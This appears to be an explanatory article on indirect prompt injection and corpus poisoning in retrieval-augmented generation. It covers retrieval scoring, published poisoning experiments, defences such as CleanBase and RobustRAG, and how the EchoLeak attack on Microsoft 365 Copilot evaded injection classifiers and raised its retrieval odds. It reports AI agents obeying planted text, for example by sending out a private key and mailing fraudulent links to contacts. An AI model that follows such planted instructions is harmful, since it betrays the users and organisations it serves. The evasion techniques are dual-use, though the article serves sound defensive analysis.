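# Indirect prompt injection through retrieval-augmented generation, and when a closed internal corpus reduces the risk

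## How retrieved text can act as an instruction

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. A program fetches text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that text. Organisations use RAG because it gives a model access to material missing from its training data, such as a staff handbook or last week's price list, without the cost of retraining.

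The method also gives outsiders a way to steer the model. Anyone who can get text into the collection the program fetches from can include instructions in it, and the model may follow them as if they came from the developer or the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, where the hostile instruction arrives in the user's message. An indirect attacker never needs to use the system. One proposed defence is to let the program fetch only from the organisation's own database records and from a closed corpus, a collection meant to hold only text that identified people inside the organisation wrote or approved. How well this works depends on how text gets from a document to the model.

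### From a document to the model's input

Suppose a furniture shop has an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can return a mattress she has already unwrapped. The assistant can fetch text from the shop's returns policy, manufacturers' manuals, and old support tickets in which customers describe their problems. These sources make up its corpus, the full set of texts the system can fetch from.

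Before a user asks a question, indexing software cuts every document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because whole documents would fill the model's input and make the relevant lines harder to find. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software saves each embedding in an index beside its passage.

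The customer's question goes through the same embedding model. Call the resulting list q, and the list for a given passage p. Retrieval systems commonly score the match between them by cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it keeps a list from scoring higher just because its numbers are larger. With lists of only three numbers, a question (1, 2, 0) scores 8 / (√5 × √14) ≈ 0.96 against a passage (2, 3, 1), and 2 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.28 against a passage (0, 1, 3). The system ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top K, where K is set by the developer and might be five.

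Both inputs to the formula come from wording alone, so an annoyed customer's long ticket about unwrapped mattresses may well outscore the official returns policy. Developers can store an author and date with each passage and filter on them, but someone has to build that extra step, and the similarity score works without it.

The program then joins the chosen passages to the developer's instructions and the customer's question. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write this step as P = Combine(T, C, f(I)), where T is the developer's prewritten template, C is the retrieved content, I is the user's request, and f(I) is the instruction that the application builds from that request. The output P is the context, meaning all the text that the model receives for one answer. The model receives it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments.

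### Why the model cannot simply keep data and instructions apart

Suppose one of the old tickets contains an instruction to give customers a different telephone number for refunds, addressed to any software that reads the ticket. If retrieval selects that ticket, the instruction appears in the same context as the developer's own instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. The term "prompt injection" already existed, but people had mostly pictured a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the person asking the question can be the victim. They built test applications on GPT-4 with mock versions of web search, email and a memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the comments of web pages that it read from a browser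 sidebar. The hidden text steered the model, in most cases for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filter missed some instructions in web pages that it caught in the chat window.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on prepared content and did not report success rates. The demonstrations showed that the attacks are possible, though one variant, hidden in code comments, worked much less well inside larger software projects. Although the paper is about web search, Greshake and colleagues noted that closed corpora are also exposed, because an attacker could poison the files used by an offline model that retrieves only personal files or documentation.

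SQL injection is a similar, older problem. Many websites use commands written in the query language SQL to pass a visitor's input to a database. If a program builds the command by pasting in the visitor's text, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database engine treats the text as a value and never as part of the command, whatever it contains.

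In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. David C grants that the two attacks look alike, because in each a program places untrusted text next to its own commands. But a database engine handles commands and values by different processes, so engineers could enforce a separation between them. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model computes a likely continuation from all of the text so far, and any part of that text can influence what the model does.

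In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a step called attention determines how strongly one token affects the processing of another. Zhang and colleagues give the score as a = hᵢᵀhⱼ / √d, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens at that point and d is the length of those lists. Like cosine similarity, this score has no term for where either token came from.

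Models have some ability to tell sources apart. Developers mark the parts of a context with role tags, which label one stretch as the user's message and another as a tool's output. These tags are tokens too, so they affect the model's computation. Companies also train models to rank instructions by source, which makes models tend to follow that ranking but does not guarantee that they will. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the ranking as a target. It acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match the rules, partly because no training process can cover every situation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but says "they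 do not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the boundary between roles in the models' internal activations. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the wording was the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then gave it a conversation placed entirely inside user tags, including passages of the model's own reasoning. The style of the writing outweighed the tag, so the classifier rated those passages as 85% likely to be the model's reasoning and 2% likely to be user text.

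Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Other features of the text might explain part of this correlation. A second experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Ye and colleagues forged passages of reasoning that led models to comply with harmful requests. When another model rewrote the forgeries in a plainer style with the argument intact, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

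Zhang and colleagues try to build the missing boundary into the model. Their application labels every token as developer instructions, model output, user input or external content, and they add a learned term to each attention score based on the labels of the two tokens involved. After retraining, the attack success rate was close to zero on four sets of test attacks. This is promising, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet does not have. The application also has to determine which label to give passages from the company's own files.

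David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. The same month, OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a statement about its web-browsing agent, according to Fortune (2025). If they are right, the practical aim is to make attacks rarer or less damaging.

### Four conditions for harm

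An attack of this kind does harm only if four things happen. Hostile text has to enter the corpus. Retrieval has to select it for somebody's question. The model has to follow it, and the system has to be able to do something harmful as a result. Loop & Retry's *How indirect prompt injection actually happens* (2026), a post on a programming blog, divides the attack at the same joints, under the names placement, retrieval, interpretation and execution. One can write the chance of harm from a given attempt as a product:

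P(harm) = P(enters) × P(retrieved, if it enters) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(damage, if followed)

An attacker needs write access, meaning a direct or indirect way to put text into the corpus. Outsiders often have it. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with no special privileges, who contributes text through product reviews, support tickets or web pages that the system indexes. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found hidden instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails.

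An attacker who plants a document in the corpus must then get it into the top K results, which takes some effort when good passages compete for the same question. But one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

The third factor varies widely. Ahmed and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 71.4% on three older models with no added defences, across direct and indirect attacks combined. Three layers of filtering and checking reduced it to 11.3%. Ye and colleagues found that OpenAI models from 2025 mostly ignored a plain command hidden in a web page. The attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model, and 26% of the time on that one. But when they added forged reasoning to the same command, success rose to between 56% and 70%. A low success rate for familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones, and attackers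 can keep rewording their commands.

An assistant that can only write answers can still do damage, for example by giving a customer a fraudster's telephone number, but one that can take actions can do more. In one of the 2023 tests, a mock email assistant read a message containing hostile instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded them the message, which other assistants might then read. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input has direct access to any tools the model can use.

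A closed corpus affects only the first of the four factors. It makes hostile text less likely to get in, but does nothing about hostile text that gets in anyway. It also keeps out planted documents that state something false without giving instructions. Those documents don't have to meet the third condition, since the model only has to repeat them.

In the NCSC article, David C advises concentrating on fixed rules, outside the model, that limit what the system can do, "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM" (large language model). Some designs of this kind label text by source and restrict the actions that untrusted text can trigger. The advice seems sound as a warning against relying on the corpus alone. It applies most strongly to filters that try to recognise hostile wording, because attackers can keep rephrasing. It applies less to controlling who may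 write to a collection, because that is ordinary access control, which software can enforce without judging what a sentence means.

Few researchers have focused on protecting the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. Of 64 papers on attacks, 42 cover attacks that begin by putting hostile material into the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences deal mainly with protecting it. Because these are counts of papers, they do not show how often real attackers use this method, but they suggest that there will be less evidence about closing a corpus than about filters and training.

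### Which route to close

A corpus usually has several ingestion routes, the paths by which text enters it, and closing some of them may achieve very little. Return to the furniture shop and suppose that its three routes admit hostile text at least once in a year with the following probabilities: 0.01 for the returns policy, which two editors maintain; 0.02 for the manufacturers' manuals; and 0.5 for the support tickets, which anyone can submit through a web form. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the routes are independent of one another. The chance that all three stay clean is then 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.5, so the chance that hostile text gets in somewhere is

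1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

If the shop takes the tickets out of the corpus, the figure drops to 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03. If it keeps the tickets and removes both the policy and the manuals, the figure is still 0.5. The second option removes the assistant's two most useful sources and adds almost no safety. The restriction has to cover the routes that strangers can use, and a policy of "mostly internal documents" may fail to do so.

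These figures depend little on whether the routes are independent. However the routes are related, the chance that at least one of them admits hostile text lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. The first figure is therefore between 0.50 and 0.53, and the figure without tickets is between 0.02 and 0.03.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that attackers do not adapt. A person who finds the web form closed may instead email the text to an employee who pastes it into a document, so closing one route can raise the probability on another. The second is that the list of routes is complete. If the shop has forgotten a fourth route, such as a shared folder where contractors drop files, and that route also has a probability of 0.5, removing the tickets still leaves the total at 0.51.

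### Stored inside and written inside

People tend to judge a document by where it is kept, so they easily overlook the ways outside text enters an internal corpus. A job applicant's CV sits in the employer's password-protected recruitment system, but the applicant wrote it. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and a system that scores CVs may follow that instruction. Company mailboxes are similar, since outsiders write much of the text that the company indexes from them. In 2025 researchers showed that an email from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot act against the recipient's interests. Storage location determines who can read a text and perhaps who can delete it, but the risk of prompt injection depends on the text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it reached the corpus.

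Database records can also carry instructions. A field that accepts only a date or an amount leaves no room for a sentence, but many records also contain a free-text field, and an outsider may be the one who fills it in. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security firm, Blue41, carried out on the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote hostile instructions in the payment description, which became part of a record in the bank's own system. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it fetched the record, including the description, and the instructions could turn its reply into a convincing phishing message. This is the firm's own account of a demonstration, not a report of an attack by criminals.

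Having an editor approve outside text before it enters the corpus works only if the editor reads the same text as the model. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with a PDF of a five-question algebra quiz. One version contained a sixth question that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, were each given the quiz and asked for worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document but answered the sixth question anyway. This was a single small test with a harmless payload. An editor who checked only the visible page would have approved the hidden question too, so an approval step has to show the editor the extracted text, which is what the indexing software will cut into passages.

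## Experiments: planting one document where strangers can write

A planted document has no effect until retrieval selects it, and it may have to compete with millions of genuine passages for five places in the retrieved results. This competition looks like a natural defence, but most experiments skipped it, so its strength was hard to judge. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe the usual shortcuts. Some researchers had the simulated user ask about the "latest email" and made the latest email the hostile one. Others built a corpus with only one hostile text to find. Such tests show whether a model obeys hostile text it has received, but not whether retrieval would have selected that text.

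### From five planted texts to one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) did include retrieval in *PoisonedRAG*. They wanted a system to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, so they wrote texts in two parts. One part gets the text retrieved, in the simplest version by repeating the question, and the other supports the false answer. They added five such texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions.

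The system passed five passages to the model, so the five planted texts could fill every place. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on six corpora. Planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages on average, but the attack succeeded on only 53% of questions. The success rate was 97% on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several encyclopedia articles, and 10% on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument.

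A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), reduces the number of texts the attacker plants to one per question, which is easier to plant and harder to notice. It still reports better results than the earlier attacks.

Attacks succeeded less often in tests of complete applications. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested question-answering systems modelled on popular open-source frameworks, which split, ranked and combined documents as a real product would. The attacker could add documents and knew roughly what users would ask, but not the exact wording. Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting replies that gave both the false answer and the true one.

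Attacks at the time focused on raising a document's rank, but De Stefano and colleagues found that a higher rank helped less than one might expect. Two plain documents worked about as well as optimised ones. The team also varied ten settings, such as passage length and the number of passages the model receives, but this did little to stop the attacks, and the most protective combination badly damaged the application. The attacks succeeded less often when the genuine documents repeated one another.

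### How one document reaches the top five

Chang and colleagues assume an attacker with few powers, who can add one item to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it or access the internals of any model. The attacker knows a question that users are likely to ask, and can send text to the embedding model and get embeddings back, as any paying customer can.

They treat the planted item as two pieces. The attack fragment carries the instruction. The trigger fragment is a short string of tokens in front of it, and its only purpose is to make the whole item resemble the question. If q is the question, d the attack fragment, x the trigger fragment and E the embedding model, the attacker wants to make this score as high as possible:

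f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ∥ d))

The sign ∥ denotes concatenation, and sim is cosine similarity. The item enters the top five if its score beats that of the fifth-best genuine passage. The attacker cannot see that passage, so they can only push the item's score as high as possible without knowing what score is enough.

Trying every possible string would take far too long. Chang and colleagues prove that finding a string that clears a given score is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. They look for a good string instead of the best one, using the established cross-entropy method. The program scores a batch of random strings, keeps the best ones, counts which tokens they have in each position, and favours those tokens when it draws the next batch. After some rounds, the strings score well. The approach suits embedding models because many of them pool the contributions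 of all the tokens in a text and are not very sensitive to token order, so the program can improve each position more or less separately.

One search takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. This costs about $0.21 per question at OpenAI's or Voyage AI's embedding prices, and $0.76 with the most expensive model in the study.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 11 public corpora from BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests. They took 100 questions from each corpus, planted one item per question, and counted a success when the item reached the top five. The attack fragment told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. Without a trigger fragment, this text never reached the top five on any corpus. Putting a copy of the question in front of it helped, but on ArguAna only about 20% of such items got through. The optimised trigger fragments did much better, and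 longer ones did better than short ones:

| Corpus | Task | Documents (millions) | 3 tokens added | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | Medical search | under 0.1 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact | Fact checking | under 0.1 | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| SCIDOCS | Finding citations | under 0.1 | 24% | 78% | 100% |
| FiQA | Financial questions | under 0.1 | 32% | 73% | 98% |
| ArguAna | Finding counterarguments | under 0.1 | 2% | 17% | 78% |
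| TREC-COVID | Medical search | 0.17 | 0.4% | 8% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | General questions | 2.7 | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| DBPedia | Finding entities | 4.6 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | General questions | 5.2 | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 5.4 | 10% | 62% | 99.8% |
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 8.8 | 8% | 35% | 74% |

Ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on eight of the eleven corpora. With about 15 tokens, retrieval rates on MS MARCO and ArguAna typically exceeded 80%.

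Unoptimised text can still be retrieved when it is about the subject of the question. The unoptimised order to answer "Yes" never got through because it has nothing to do with any of the questions, so it scores badly against all of them. Chang and colleagues also planted single texts that stated a falsehood about the subject of the question, with no trigger fragment. These reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. Competition from genuine passages thus keeps out off-subject text well but is much less effective against a plausible lie. This probably explains why De Stefano and colleagues did so well with plain documents, which also stated false information on the subject.

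### Why a large corpus does not protect

Chang and colleagues found no relation between the size of a corpus and its resistance to the attack. With ten added tokens, the average retrieval rate was 95% for the five corpora with fewer than 100,000 documents and 94% for the five with more than two million. With three tokens, the average was 46% for the small corpora and 16% for the large ones, though rates varied widely within each group.

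Corpus size matters so little because a planted item competes only with the passages that score highest for the query. Suppose that the furniture shop's five best passages about returning an unwrapped mattress score 0.84, 0.79, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.58. A planted item has to beat 0.58 to enter the top five. Adding a million passages about lawnmowers doesn't change that threshold, but adding four passages about mattress returns that each score 0.80 raises it to 0.80.

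Chang and colleagues define the competition level as the score of the fifth-best genuine passage. On NFCorpus it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. A corpus is therefore harder to attack when it contains many relevant documents, though a large total number of documents does not by itself have this effect.

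Organisations that maintain their documents try to keep one authoritative page on each subject and delete the rest. This is good for accuracy, but it leaves weak matches in fourth and fifth place among the retrieved passages, so a planted document that gets past the editors may surface more easily in a small, tidy corpus than in a large, untidy one. This is an inference from the mechanism, because none of these experiments used a company's curated documents. It suggests that the benefit of closing a corpus has to come from keeping hostile text out.

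The attacker also needs to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Chang and colleagues compared eight models on the financial corpus, FiQA. When the attacker tuned the trigger fragment on the same model the target used, the planted item reached the top five for 90–100% of questions. Larger and newer models were no more resistant than small ones. Fragments tuned on one model often failed on another, and those tuned on the other seven models worked against OpenAI's model only 0–30% of the time. Fragments tuned on OpenAI's model transferred better, reaching the top five in 74% of cases on average across all eight models. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret should therefore help somewhat, but an attacker who can plant several items could tune each one on a different popular model.

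### From the top five to a harmful act

For the attack to work, the model must also follow the planted instruction once the text is retrieved. Chang and colleagues gave the retrieved passages, including the one planted item, to a range of open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, and checked whether the model answered "Yes" as instructed. Success rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model and corpus, with an average of about 65%. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that an attacker can reliably hijack nearly any model once the text is in the top five. Instruction-tuned models were generally more vulnerable.

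A second set of tests used an assistant that could search mail, list contacts, send messages and run programs. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Chang and colleagues used one employee's mailbox from the public archive of emails from Enron, the former energy company. Another model wrote ten questions that this employee might ask, such as how to correct a mistake in a recorded deal. The team planted one email per question and ran each test five times.

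The best-known result comes from a version in which one agent searched the mail, others wrote and ran code, and a coordinator passed tasks between them. The user asked only for a summary of the emails on some subject. In 80% of runs, the system ran the attacker's program and sent out a private key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. (The abstract gives the rate as "over 80%", but the results table gives 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.) When a single GPT-4o agent had all the tools, it ran the program in only 2–4% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the team version was more vulnerable because the agent that runs code never receives the suspicious email, only a request from another agent, which it treats as trusted.

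The single agent followed the attacker's instructions much more often when the harm looked like office work. It sent a fraudulent link to every contact in 92–99% of runs, but gave the attacker's fixed answer, "Yes", in at most 16%. The planted email reached the top five almost every time in both cases, so the difference came from what the attacker asked for.

The email tests also show that an attacker may not need the clever search. In all but one task, an email that began with a plain copy of the user's question always reached the top five. Excluding outside email from the corpus would have stopped all of these attacks, as long as no employee copied an attacker's text into a document the assistant could read.

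### Defences at the retrieval step

Chang and colleagues tried three defences meant to keep the planted item out of the top five results. One rewords the user's question before the search, so that a fragment tuned to one wording no longer matches. On most corpora this lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points. The rate fell further on TREC-COVID, to about 44%, and on MS MARCO, to 68%. It recovered fully when the attacker tuned the fragment on several wordings at once.

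Another defence measures perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Trigger fragments tend to be jumbled, so planted items averaged 154, compared with 47 for genuine documents. But repetition makes text easier to predict, and when the attacker pasted the hostile text in twice, its perplexity dropped to 14, below the average for genuine documents. A filter could also flag unusually low values, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

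They also tried blanking out words in the documents. Blanking random words had almost no effect. Blanking only the tokens of the trigger fragment did help, but a defender has no easy way to find them because many are ordinary words, such as "business", the most common one in the financial corpus.

They did not test hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, or reranking, in which a slower and more accurate model reorders the candidates, and they acknowledge that these might weaken the attack. De Stefano and colleagues tested both and found little protection, but against older attacks. Trigger fragments that exploit one embedding model might work less well against a system that also counts matching keywords.

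### Web pages that anyone can edit

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the open web, which is close to the opposite of a closed corpus. A deep-research agent takes a question, chooses and runs many web searches, and writes a report with citations. Anyone can add text to the web, but an attacker does not know what the user will ask or what the agent will search for, and cannot make a search engine return a particular page. The attacker therefore adds text to pages that agents already tend to read.

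The researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable contract or choosing antivirus software. Pages with content from ordinary users, mainly on Reddit, made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. The agents also retrieved some of these pages repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions about comparing products.

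For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that an agent had retrieved most often. They inserted about 13 words into the search engine's summary of that page to recommend an invented product or business. They made this change in their own software, between the search engine and the agent, so no false text went onto the live web.

Each agent retrieved the altered page in 57–76% of its runs. In those runs, the final report named the invention 38–51% of the time. The abstract gives the 38–51% range without mentioning that it covers only runs where the page was retrieved. Over all runs the rate was 22–37%, which is a better measure of what an attacker would achieve. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to up to three threads per topic. The added text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invention still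 appeared in 18–31% of reports.

The added text was an ordinary-looking recommendation with no instruction in it, so training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text would do little to stop this attack.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said they were already seeing such attempts. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports recommended a compound that does not exist. They did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false text, but they did count the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's equivalent.

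One of the defences they tried resembles closing a corpus. They blocked eight sites that publish user content and reran the questions on Co-STORM. This removes the attacker's way in through those sites, but the list will miss other places where strangers can write. Pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss is small. The researchers caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it could miss the loss of first-hand experience that people share on forums.

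Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov contrast the open web with the fixed corpora of ordinary RAG, whose owners know the sources in advance and limit who can write to them. They call the usual assumption that attackers can write to such corpora "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". An attacker can add text to the web for free but can't be sure that an agent will read it. If the figures of Chang and colleagues carry over to curated corpora, the harder part there is planting the document, since getting it read costs about 21 cents.

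### Detecting planted documents, or outvoting them

An organisation that cannot close its corpus might search it for planted documents. Jin and colleagues designed CleanBase to do this before anyone asks a question. It relies on attackers planting several similar texts for the same question, a common practice since PoisonedRAG. The software links each document to the ten others most similar to it and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores on those links. It keeps only links that score above μ + 2.5σ, then removes any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

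On average, CleanBase missed 6% of the texts from the basic version of PoisonedRAG, and the attack's success rate fell from 53% to 8%. It missed 34% of the texts from a version that uses the internals of the retrieval model. An attacker who knew exactly how CleanBase worked could make the planted texts less alike, and CleanBase then missed 96% of them. Making the texts less alike also weakened the attack somewhat.

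An attacker can escape CleanBase more simply by planting fewer documents, since one or two can never form a group of three. Jin and colleagues argue that this makes attacks less effective, which is true of the attacks they tested. But the attack of Chang and colleagues uses a single item per question, and CleanBase's design has no way to catch a lone item. It might catch an attacker who targets many questions with the same attack fragment, because those items would resemble one another, but neither paper tests this.

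CleanBase also removes some genuine documents. On Natural Questions it removed 1.8% of them, or roughly 48,000. This hardly affected the answers, because other documents contained the same information. In a company's corpus, important information may appear in fewer documents. CleanBase looks for groups of near-identical documents, and a company's corpus is also likely to contain legitimate ones, such as each year's version of a policy.

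RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), limits what a planted passage can do if it reaches the top five. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. Because the model never processes the groups together, a planted passage can affect only its own group's answer and cannot make the model disregard passages in other groups.

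In a simplified version, the system makes each of five passages its own group and takes a vote, ignoring any reply of "don't know". If one passage is planted, the attacker has one vote, so the correct answer wins if at least two of the four genuine passages contain it and ties if only one does. Real answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" are the same mountain, for example, and much of the work on RobustRAG went into combining such answers.

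*PRA-RAG* (2026) develops the idea by drawing several sets of three texts from the eight retrieved and combining their contents. Its standard test includes one planted text among the eight. Such methods can be slow. Jin and colleagues measured 163 seconds per question for ReliabilityRAG, a related system that also generates a separate answer from each document, compared with 8 seconds for ordinary retrieval. Voting is also easier to apply to short factual answers than to a long report or a decision to send an email.

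CleanBase and RobustRAG both work best when genuine documents repeat one another, so they suit encyclopedias and large web collections better than a small corpus with one page on each subject. Protecting that kind of small corpus depends more on controlling who can write to it.

### What the experiments take for granted

In all of these experiments, the attacker can already write to something the system reads. The experiments treat one of the four conditions for harm, that hostile text enters, as certain and measure what follows. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often a planted document would get into a corpus that only a few editors can change.

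Most of the attacks also require the attacker to make a good guess at what users will ask. This is probably not very hard with a customer service or staff assistant, where many people ask the same things. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, call this requirement a strong assumption and remove it, but their attacker must also be able to add text to the user's question on its way to the system. They acknowledge that strict checks on the provenance of new documents would reduce the attacker's capabilities.

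The language models in these tests are now old. The email tests used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the deep-research agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and De Stefano and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may follow crude planted instructions less often, so the 80% figure from the email test is a poor guide to current products. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer, because ranking happens before the language model reads anything and some of the embedding models tested date from 2025. A better language model might also be more likely to reject a planted falsehood, but if the only passage on a subject is false, the model has little in its context to check it against.

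## Microsoft 365 Copilot: email from outside in a company's index

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In 2025 and again in 2026, security researchers showed that a stranger could make it send out private information by emailing one employee. This was possible even though Copilot seems far less exposed than an agent that searches the open web, since only an organisation's own staff can use it and it answers from the organisation's own data.

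### What Copilot retrieves

When an employee asks a question, Copilot uses Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's programs access to a customer's data, to search for relevant information. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and past Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Embrace The Red, a security blog, found that Copilot has separate tools for searching chats, email, files and meetings.

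Copilot fetches only what the employee asking the question is already allowed to read. That rule stops a junior clerk from using the assistant to read the finance director's mail, but it does not limit who can write to a mailbox. Anyone who knows the address can, so an attacker can get hostile text into the corpus with almost no effort. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the 2025 attack, assumes only that the email gets through the ordinary spam filter, which is plausible for a message with only business prose and no attachment.

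In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2024) listed what an outside attacker needs: a way in, a way to control the instructions, and a way out. The list was a reply to an imagined chief executive who accepts the risk of Copilot because "it's only internal after all". The same month, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, described how researchers including Johann Rehberger had already combined prompt injection with invisible characters to steal data through Copilot. Microsoft patched that flaw without explaining how.

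### EchoLeak, step by step

Ravia's team at Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, built the EchoLeak attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The researchers call it "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email.

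Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the attack had to get past each of them.

Microsoft ran classifiers meant to catch prompt injections, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reached the model. The researchers got past them by writing the email as though its instructions were for the recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Office email is full of requests to collect figures and send them somewhere, so a filter that blocked every such message would block many legitimate ones. Ravia considers detection difficult but not impossible, and attributes the difficulty to a shortage of realistic training examples.

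**Retrieval.** The only safeguard at this step was competition from the rest of the mailbox. An attacker who prepares an email for one likely question has to wait until somebody asks it, so Ravia's team wrote one very long email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a different office subject, such as induction for new staff or leave of absence, with the same instructions underneath. They expected the indexing software to split the email into passages, so that each section would compete separately for questions on its own subject.

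Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose each section reaches the top results for 1% of the questions that an employee asks, and no two sections match the same question. An email with one section then has a 1% chance of retrieval per question, and an email with 20 sections has a 20% chance. If the employee asks ten unrelated questions, the chance that Copilot retrieves the email at least once is

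1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 with one section, and 1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 with twenty.

Real sections would overlap somewhat, which would lower the second figure. But the email stays in the mailbox while the employee keeps asking questions, so it has more chances to be retrieved.

The team had considered using altered copies of one passage to cover many subjects. Swapping or adding a few characters leaves a text readable to a language model but can change its embedding considerably. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not predict which subjects the copies would match, and they used plain headings instead. That choice is consistent with Chang and colleagues' email tests, in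 which an ordinary copy of the user's question nearly always got the planted message retrieved.

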